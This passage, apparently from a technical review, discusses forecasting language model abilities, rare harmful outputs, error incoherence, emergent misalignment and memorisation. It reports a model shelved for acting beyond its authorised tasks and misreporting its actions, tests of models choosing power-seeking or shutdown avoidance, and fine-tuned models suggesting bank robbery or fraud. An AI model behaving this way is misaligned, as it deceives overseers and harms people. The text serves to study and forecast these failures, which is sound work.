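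One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing when its prompt included one worked example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. But PaLM, a Google model with the same general design, later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs of training compute, roughly eight times as much as GPT-3. Wei and colleagues caution that such thresholds are not fixed, because better training data might lower them.

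### Does the scoring create the jumps?

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer has *k* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent. Then

$$\text{exact-match accuracy}\approx p^{k}$$

This is the same multiplication that made a specific fifty-token passage so improbable in the first section. For a ten-token answer it gives:

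| Accuracy per token | Expected number of wrong tokens | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

A modest improvement per token, from 0.80 to 0.95, raises the exact matches from 11 to 60 percent. The low rates at the lower end of the table also explain why small models seem to have no ability. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

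Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of exact matches, the same outputs showed steady improvement with size. When they kept exact matching but used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. These were exact matching and multiple-choice grading, which gives one point if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

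The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench scores came from those two metrics. If most of the scores did, most of the jumps would too, whatever caused them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a better test on LaMDA, a Google model family. They rescored the same tasks using the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps on purpose. Small image-processing networks improved smoothly at reconstructing pictures, but their scores jumped when the researchers counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

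Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. But the paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it states that this does not show that language models cannot have such abilities.

### What the reply leaves unexplained

Exact-match scoring accounts for only part of the jump in GPT-3's addition scores. If each digit of a three-digit answer is an independent token, the rise from 8 to 80 percent exact matches between the two largest models means that accuracy per digit more than doubled, from 43 to 93 percent. The published results include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so they can't show whether that rise was gradual.

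Exact matching is also often the right standard. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Predicting a smoother metric helps forecasters only if they can convert the prediction into the rate of correct answers, and the conversion magnifies errors. Suppose a forecaster expects 99 percent accuracy per token, which means 37 percent of hundred-token answers would be correct. If the model reaches 98 percent per token instead, only 13 percent of those answers are correct.

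Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection about scoring and called it "at best an incomplete explanation". On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even while small models' scores stayed near chance, so these models were making progress that the scores did not show. But this finding did not let the researchers predict the size at which the scores would rise, or explain why the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning improve when they do.

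Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey of the dispute, reports cases where models that differ only in their random seed, which sets random choices made in training, fall into two groups. If half the models learn a task completely and half do not learn it at all, the average score is 50 percent, but no single model scores 50. The average may then rise smoothly with size even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. A developer who can train only one large model cannot tell from the average which group it will fall into.

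The models in the original dispute date from 2022 or earlier, so their thresholds are now of historical interest. Later work has focused on whether anyone can predict the scores that developers actually report.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Models' scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, even though the answers are short and the options are known. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated why. ("Downstream" refers to performance on tasks, as opposed to the loss in pretraining.) They used twelve benchmarks and five families of open models with at most 13 billion parameters. The families included copies saved at different stages of training, and the researchers estimated the compute used to train each copy as six times its number of parameters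 times the number of tokens it was trained on.

They followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score:

1. Take the log probability of the correct option among all possible continuations.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide that by the total probability of the listed options.
4. Give one point if the correct option comes out highest, and none otherwise.

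After each step, they calculated how closely the result for each question tracked compute across a model family. A rank correlation of 1 means every increase in compute raised the result. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 after the first step. The second step cannot change a ranking. After the third, only 40 percent of the questions were still above 0.75, and the fourth step reduced that share further. The other benchmarks followed the same pattern.

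The third step makes scores hard to predict because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If three wrong options have 0.2 each, the model scores a point. If one wrong option has 0.5, the model scores nothing. More compute generally raised the probabilities of both the correct and wrong options, but by very uneven amounts. For a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

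These variations do not cancel out over many questions, because the score on each question depends on whether one particular wrong option becomes more probable than the correct one. A forecaster would therefore need a separate trend for every wrong option of every question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this may be possible but had not tried it. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation. The same switch had removed the jumps in the 2023 paper, but a curve without jumps can still be hard to predict.

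The study's explanation covers multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the probabilities that base models from before 2025 assign to the listed options. It applies less to current models that reason at length before writing the letter of their answer. The study's correlations also measure whether scores rise with compute, which is easier to establish than the score a larger model will get.

### How often do the forecasts hold?

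Many researchers now forecast in two stages. They predict the loss from compute, and then the score from the loss. In the favourable case, the score *y* on a task follows a simple curve,

$$y=a\,e^{c\mathcal{L}}+b$$

where 𝓛 is the loss on a chosen sample of text and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this case occurs. They went back to 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024, in a paper whose title claims that language models "scale reliably" on downstream tasks. Only 18 of them, or 39 percent, fitted such a law closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend, or shot up late in a way that is difficult to extrapolate.

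The choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse a conclusion. Gadre and colleagues had trained models on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. For CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama looked like the better training data at a given loss when the loss was measured on C4 text, but C4 looked better when the loss was measured on computer code. The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons.

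Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. On three of them, the teams' results showed clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, one team's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve, although the teams had used different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The other team's losses covered a wider range, and the trend appeared there.

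The BoolQ case suggests that some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look regular with more or larger models, so 39 percent is not a general success rate for scaling laws. The figure could also be too high, because Lourie and colleagues checked how well curves fit existing results, whereas the yardstick's third condition requires success on new cases.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 paper, Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends in the average over dozens of benchmarks than in individual tasks. The average is useful for deciding whether to fund a training run, but less useful to anyone who needs one particular ability.

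### Forecasts since 2025

Understanding had improved somewhat by 2026. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review from August, still describes downstream results as mixed and concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. But it also reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss and pretraining data have the same abilities, even when they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). This finding fits the trouble with C4 and RedPajama, where the pretraining data differed.

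*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, instead of choosing a formula, to extend a model's accuracy curve from the part already observed and the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. The method needs the early part of the curve, and it doesn't explain why the curve for a given task has the shape it does.

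Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score a base model with a given amount of pretraining compute can reach after other developers train it further. They tested their forecasts on models released later. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 percent of models at each level of compute should score below. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, this limit was 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 percent on the hardest problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

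They divided thousands of open-weight models into four periods, fitted the ceiling to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models under the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On MATH, and to a lesser extent IFEval, too many new models scored above the ceiling in the earliest comparison.

The two-point standard is looser than it sounds, because a ceiling too high for any model to exceed would cover 100 percent of models and pass. Zhang and colleagues guard against this with a second measure, which penalises needlessly high ceilings, and that measure was stable on the same four benchmarks. But a flat ceiling that ignored compute also did fairly well. On new models, it missed the intended coverage by an average of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped ceiling, and it scored about a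 quarter worse on the second measure.

The test was also easy in other ways. Each later period lasted only three months, and Zhang and colleagues checked only levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered. The rolling comparisons stop in March 2025, although they also evaluated about 2,400 models released up to March 2026. The results support short-range forecasts of what models can do with a given amount of compute, but they don't show that anyone can forecast the abilities of a model much larger than those already built.

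The ceiling on MATH may have moved because methods for training models after pretraining improved. Base models already scored close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that mainly tests knowledge, but well below it on mathematics and instruction following, where much of the performance came from later training. Better methods for that training can raise the mathematics ceiling without any change in pretraining compute, so a forecast based on pretraining compute alone will miss the improvement.

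### Predicting success on a single question

A model's average benchmark score is a poor predictor of whether it will answer a particular question correctly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues try to predict success on individual questions.

They wrote 18 rubrics that rate what a question demands, from 0 for nothing to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. A question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

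Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 on a scale and a question demands 4, it will probably fail. For the forecasts, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict each model's successes from the ratings.

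They measured the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a question the model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the forest scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, differing by about four percentage points on average even on new benchmarks.

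The researchers compared the forest with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from each question's text. The language model matched the forest on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. Training it took 300 hours on a GPU for each model under study, while the forest took four seconds on a laptop processor. The forest's advantage on new tasks suggests that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. However, part of any such score comes from mixing very easy and very hard tasks, which are simple to tell apart.

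The ability profiles also help separate the effects of size and training. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on size. Reasoning models were stronger on the logical and quantitative scales, even when fairly small. This agrees with the moving ceiling on MATH.

However, the forest is trained on a model's own results, so it cannot forecast the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. The 15 models, which include GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, are also no longer current. On new benchmarks, the forecasts worsened most for the reasoning models, with AUROC falling by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Because o1 answered 84 percent of the set correctly, there were relatively few failures to learn from. Stronger models would leave even fewer unless the set included harder questions.

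## Can rare or unwanted behaviour be forecast before release?

Testing a model before release can change its developer's plans. Rai (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests of the finished system showed it acting beyond its authorised tasks and misreporting what it had done.

But a test can only catch behaviour that occurs during the test. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million queries. The chance that a test of 10,000 queries includes at least one case is

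$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.01$$

so the test will miss the behaviour 99 times out of 100. If the released model then answers ten million queries a day, the behaviour will occur about ten times a day.

A test that finds no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If *n* independent queries produce no failures, then with 95 percent confidence the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*. After 10,000 queries without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at ten million queries a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million queries without a failure.

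### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, get more information out of a small test by estimating the probability that each query will produce the harmful behaviour. They call this the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether each answer was harmful, so a query that gets a harmless answer in 99 runs out of 100 will probably pass, even though its elicitation probability is 1 percent.

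Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually include some that are worse than any in the test. The method forecasts how much worse:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, either from the model's token probabilities or by sampling many answers and counting.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
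3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share *S* of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Extend the line to the point where *S* is 1/*n*. This gives the score that only one query in *n* should reach:

$$Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

5. Convert that score back to a probability:

$$Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before *b* in step 4, which doesn't follow from the line before it and is probably a slip.)

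The straight line in step 3 comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel shape, for which log *S* falls in a nearly straight line at high scores.

In practice, this means that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the line gives 10<sup>−4</sup> for the worst query in 100 and 10<sup>−3</sup> for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its size, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

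| Number of queries | Exponent | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

A developer may care less about the worst query than about the chance that the behaviour occurs at all. If each query runs once, that chance is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

and it can be high even when no single query is dangerous. With 100,000 queries that each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, it is 63 percent.

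### How accurate are these forecasts?

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, making forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries and checking the forecasts against much larger sets. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. They compared their method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table converts the average forecasting errors into factors, so 50 means a typical forecast was 50 times too high or too low.

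| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence (from 1,000 test queries) | 20 | 320 |

The method is clearly more accurate than the simpler one, but its average error, a factor of 50, is still large. Its forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If that share and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent were wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method more often overestimated the risk, which is the safer error. It underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the normal distribution.

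Two further experiments were closer to real use. In one, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether some query in the larger set would succeed more than half the time. The other experiment tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, would lead it to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. A forecast is most needed when no prompt in the small test has made the bad option the likelier one. In those cases, the method's average error in predicting the highest probability was 0.14, a modest improvement on the 0.18 from using a normal distribution.

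All these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. The experiments guaranteed this by drawing both sets from the same pool. Developers can approximate it by taking test queries from past use or a small public trial, but people find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when one fails. The experiments also mostly extrapolated by a factor of a thousand or less, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million from a line fitted to ten points. The yardstick's third condition is that a forecast holds on new cases, and the method therefore meets it only roughly and only for new queries of the same kind.

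Very small probabilities are hard to measure. Sampling 100 answers per query will rarely distinguish an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 from zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper, uses importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the alteration. If a harmful answer is a thousand times as likely under the altered model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but keep shifting their effort towards partial answers that seem likely to lead to the behaviour. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that estimators can still be systematically biased or return zero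 for the rarest events.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time needs a different remedy from one that gives a different wrong answer in each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask which kind of failure to expect from more capable models. They run a model at least 30 times on each question and split its error into two parts:

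$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers scatter around that average. The incoherence of the errors is the variance divided by the total error, each summed over all the questions.

Their main results use a version of this split based on log probabilities, but they report similar patterns with the Brier score, which is easier to work through by hand. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct:

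| Answers over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A in 90% of runs, B in 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The third model is by far the most accurate and always makes the same mistake, yet it has the highest incoherence score. The measure evidently differs from what most people mean by "incoherence".

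Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The models' errors were more incoherent on questions they reasoned about for longer. Difficulty might explain this, since harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. They found more incoherence in the runs with longer than median reasoning, although accuracy was about the same.

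*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that this comparison doesn't settle the matter. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions and be little evidence about the models. Hägele and colleagues also found that giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length itself is not the cause. Long reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign that a model's errors will be inconsistent, but cutting it short might not help.

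The results on model size are mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. From these and other results, they conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

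In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. He also objects that the paper's definition would count a highly capable model as very incoherent if its variance were small but still larger than its tiny bias, so a high incoherence score gives no assurance that a model won't pursue harmful goals competently. Finally, he argues that experiments on small models can't support conclusions about superhuman ones.

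Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied in the comments on the essay. He apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy, and said the team had revised it to make clear that incoherence means only the share of error due to variance. The April version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence". He still defended the conclusion, arguing that measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do. He also rejected RobertM's charge that the paper assumes away deceptive models, saying that a model that secretly pursued its own goal would make consistent errors, which would show up as bias.

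The arithmetic in the table weakens that last reply. A model that randomly pursued the same harmful goal in one run out of ten would match the third row, and the measure would count nine-tenths of its error as variance. RobertM is also right that the evidence on size is too mixed to extrapolate from.

Separating bias from variance still helps in choosing a remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of several runs of o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs and the bias did not change. Repetition can therefore correct scattered errors when a question can be asked again, but it can't undo an action such as deleting a file or correct a mistake the model makes every time.

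### Emergent misalignment

People can only forecast a rare behaviour if they have thought of it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported one that few people would have thought to test for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here means that narrow training changed the model's behaviour broadly, not that the behaviour appeared above a certain model size, as in the debate about abilities.

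Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and call the effect surprising because people would describe the training data (e.g. "insecure code") very differently from the result (e.g. "generally evil"). However, they made this judgement after seeing the result. Predictions that researchers had written down beforehand would be better evidence of how unexpected it was.

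Wang and colleagues found the same effect outside code when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked it 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong advice in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

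To find the cause of the misalignment, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a model's hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large set, here 2.1 million. Each feature is a direction in the hidden state and often corresponds to a recognisable theme. They picked out 1,000 features that had become more active after the harmful fine-tuning, tested whether strengthening each one increased misalignment, and kept the ten with the greatest effect. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

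They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a character who gives such advice, along with that character's other habits. Reasoning models gave some support to this account, because their written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

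The steering results alone could exaggerate the features' role, since Wang and colleagues chose the ten features because they steered misalignment strongly. But the toxic persona feature was also more active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activity separated those models perfectly from the aligned ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and could also raise or lower misalignment by changing those features. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates the features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. These results come close to meeting the yardstick's fourth condition, a cause confirmed by intervention, although they don't explain why some models are more susceptible than others.

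The explanation also led to an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice or three-quarters of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when 5 percent of the examples were bad and the answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. They acknowledge that their case was easy, because they already knew what to look for and the behaviour was common once it appeared. Finding a feature for a failure that nobody has yet seen would be harder.

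Later studies disagree about how widespread the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time. Differences in training data and scoring may explain some of the gap. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and thirteen datasets under one procedure. It shows that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways, so a single rate is a poor definition of the phenomenon.

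The damage is at least easy to limit in the cases studied so far. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learn the narrow task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early avoids most of the harm. Wang and colleagues almost completely reversed the misalignment of their insecure-code model by training it on 120 examples of secure code.

### Forecasting misalignment from training data

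Developers would prefer to know whether a dataset will cause unwanted behaviour before they fine-tune a model on it, especially as fine-tuning can have other unintended effects, such as making the model reproduce memorised books. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of how well this behaviour can be predicted, with more than 5,000 questions. Each question names a model, a dataset and a failure such as deception or flattery, and asks for the probability that fine-tuning will significantly increase that failure. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models to get the answers.

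When asked directly, 17 leading language models forecast poorly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. So even in 2026, when emergent misalignment was well known, these models did not reliably predict it from a sample of the data.

Chen and colleagues did better by breaking the problem into four measurements:

- how often the failure had appeared after earlier fine-tuning runs
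- how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards that failure, as judged by a language model that inspects the data
- the highest such score for any of the failures, as a sign of generally corrupting data
- how often the model shows the failure before fine-tuning

A logistic regression, a standard formula, combined the measurements into a probability. It reached an AUROC of 0.80 when tested on the five most capable models in the set and on datasets it had not seen. Of the two scores for the dataset, it relied almost entirely on the one listed third. This suggests that the method is better at recognising generally corrupting data than at predicting which failure the data will cause.

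The improvement in the probabilities themselves was smaller. The failure increased in about 22 percent of the test cases, so always forecasting 22 percent would give a Brier score of about 0.17, where lower is better. The regression scored 0.13. It was also trained on multiple-choice answers, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a collection of real training conversations, the resulting models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

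## How is memorised text defined and counted?

To count memorised passages under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, researchers must decide which prompts to try, how many times to try them, and how closely the output must match the original. They have chosen differently, and their counts for the same model and text can differ by a factor of seven.

### Planted secrets

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) measured memorisation by planting secrets, called canaries, in a model's training data. One canary was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". Nothing else in the data could help the model predict those nine digits, so if it assigns them a higher probability than other nine-digit numbers, it must have memorised them.

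After training, the researchers compute the probability of the sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers and sort the numbers from most to least probable. If *R* is the set of candidates and the planted number comes in position *rank*, then

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

A number ranked first among a billion candidates has an exposure of 29.9, one ranked thousandth has 19.9, and one ranked in the middle has 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need when working down the list. In this case the planted number ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked number, which differed from it by one digit.

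Exposure can reveal memorisation that does not appear in ordinary output. After "The random number is", the most probable next digit was 0, so greedy decoding from those words would have missed the planted number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, still uses exposure because it detects slight increases in the probability of the right code, even when the generated answers show no sign of memorisation.

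Carlini and colleagues also tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. They planted a phrase of random words 10,000 times, but it reached an exposure of only about 10, meaning that roughly one in a thousand alternative phrases was still at least as probable. By contrast, a translation model trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences fully memorised its canary after four insertions.

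Only people who control a model's training can use the method. It measures how readily the model memorises random codes, but does not identify the real passages it has memorised. A real paragraph has no obvious list of equally plausible alternatives to rank it against.

### Discoverable and extractable memorisation

To test for discoverable extraction, the tester splits a known training passage into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether the greedy continuation matches the suffix exactly. Both parts are usually 50 tokens long, because a model can often complete much shorter text without having memorised it. The test is repeatable and takes little compute. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* cites Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama among the models whose developers have published results from it.

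To test for memorisation, a tester needs to know what was in the training data. A negative result applies only to the prompt tried. ChatGPT, for example, failed to complete passages it had already recited.

Nasr and colleagues separately define extractable memorisation as training text that someone without access to the training data can make the model produce. This is closer to an attacker's position, but any count is a minimum because an attacker may later find a prompt that nobody has tried yet. The definition must also exclude trivial prompts, such as one that contains the whole passage and asks the model to repeat it.

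Researchers don't agree on what the term means, either. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use "extractable memorization" for a passage whose suffix is highly probable after its own prefix, which is close to what others call discoverable extraction. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, propose a stricter meaning with two conditions:

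- The model gives the passage a higher probability than predictability alone would explain, judged against similar text that was not in its training data.
- A fixed procedure reproduces the passage within a stated number of queries, with near certainty.

Two teams could therefore report different rates of "extractable memorisation" for the same model even if they agreed on all the facts. The yardstick's first condition requires a definition that two teams would apply in the same way, and the term meets it only when they also state the procedure.

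### Counterfactual memorisation

Suppose a model completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", and that sentence was in its training data. The model may have memorised it, or it may only have learned that John Doe is a common placeholder name. Counterfactual memorisation, a definition that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, separates these cases by asking what the model would have done without the sentence:

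$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[L(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}\big[L(A(S'),x)\big]$$

Here *A(S)* is the model trained on the dataset *S*, and *L* is its accuracy on the passage *x*. The first term averages this accuracy over training sets that include the passage, and the second over training sets that leave it out. If models complete a passage 60 percent of the time when trained on it and 55 percent when not, the score is only 0.05, because most of the success comes from general knowledge.

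This is the only one of the four definitions that directly measures the effect of training on a particular passage, but it requires retraining. Tiwari and colleagues had to train 50 extra models for each random seed to score 50 passages on a small, 124-million-parameter model. Retraining a large production model that many times would be unaffordable.

Counterfactual memorisation scores can be surprisingly low for text that appears many times. If the training data holds a hundred copies of a poem and researchers remove one, the retrained model will probably reproduce the poem just as well. The score for that copy will then be close to zero, although a discoverable-extraction test would count the poem as memorised. Researchers have to decide whether to measure the effect of removing one copy or all of them.

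Tiwari and colleagues propose a substitute for counterfactual memorisation that needs less computation. They divide a suffix's probability after its own prefix by its average probability after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. A low ratio suggests that the suffix is simply common. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, between 55 and 90 percent of the sequences that earlier methods would label as memorised had ratios too low to count as memorised under this test. That share depends on the cutoffs, however, and the evidence that the ratio tracks counterfactual memorisation comes from 50 examples, all ending in names, where the correlation was 0.71. The result shows that the methods disagree widely, but not that most reported memorisation is spurious.

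### The probability of a whole passage

Most newer measures replace the yes-or-no greedy test with the generation probability of the suffix. For a 50-token suffix *z*, this is

$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{50}\Pr(z_t\mid \text{prefix},z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

If every token has the same probability, the results are:

| Probability per token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Average number of runs per exact copy |
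|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 194 |
| 0.87 | 0.1% | about 1,060 |

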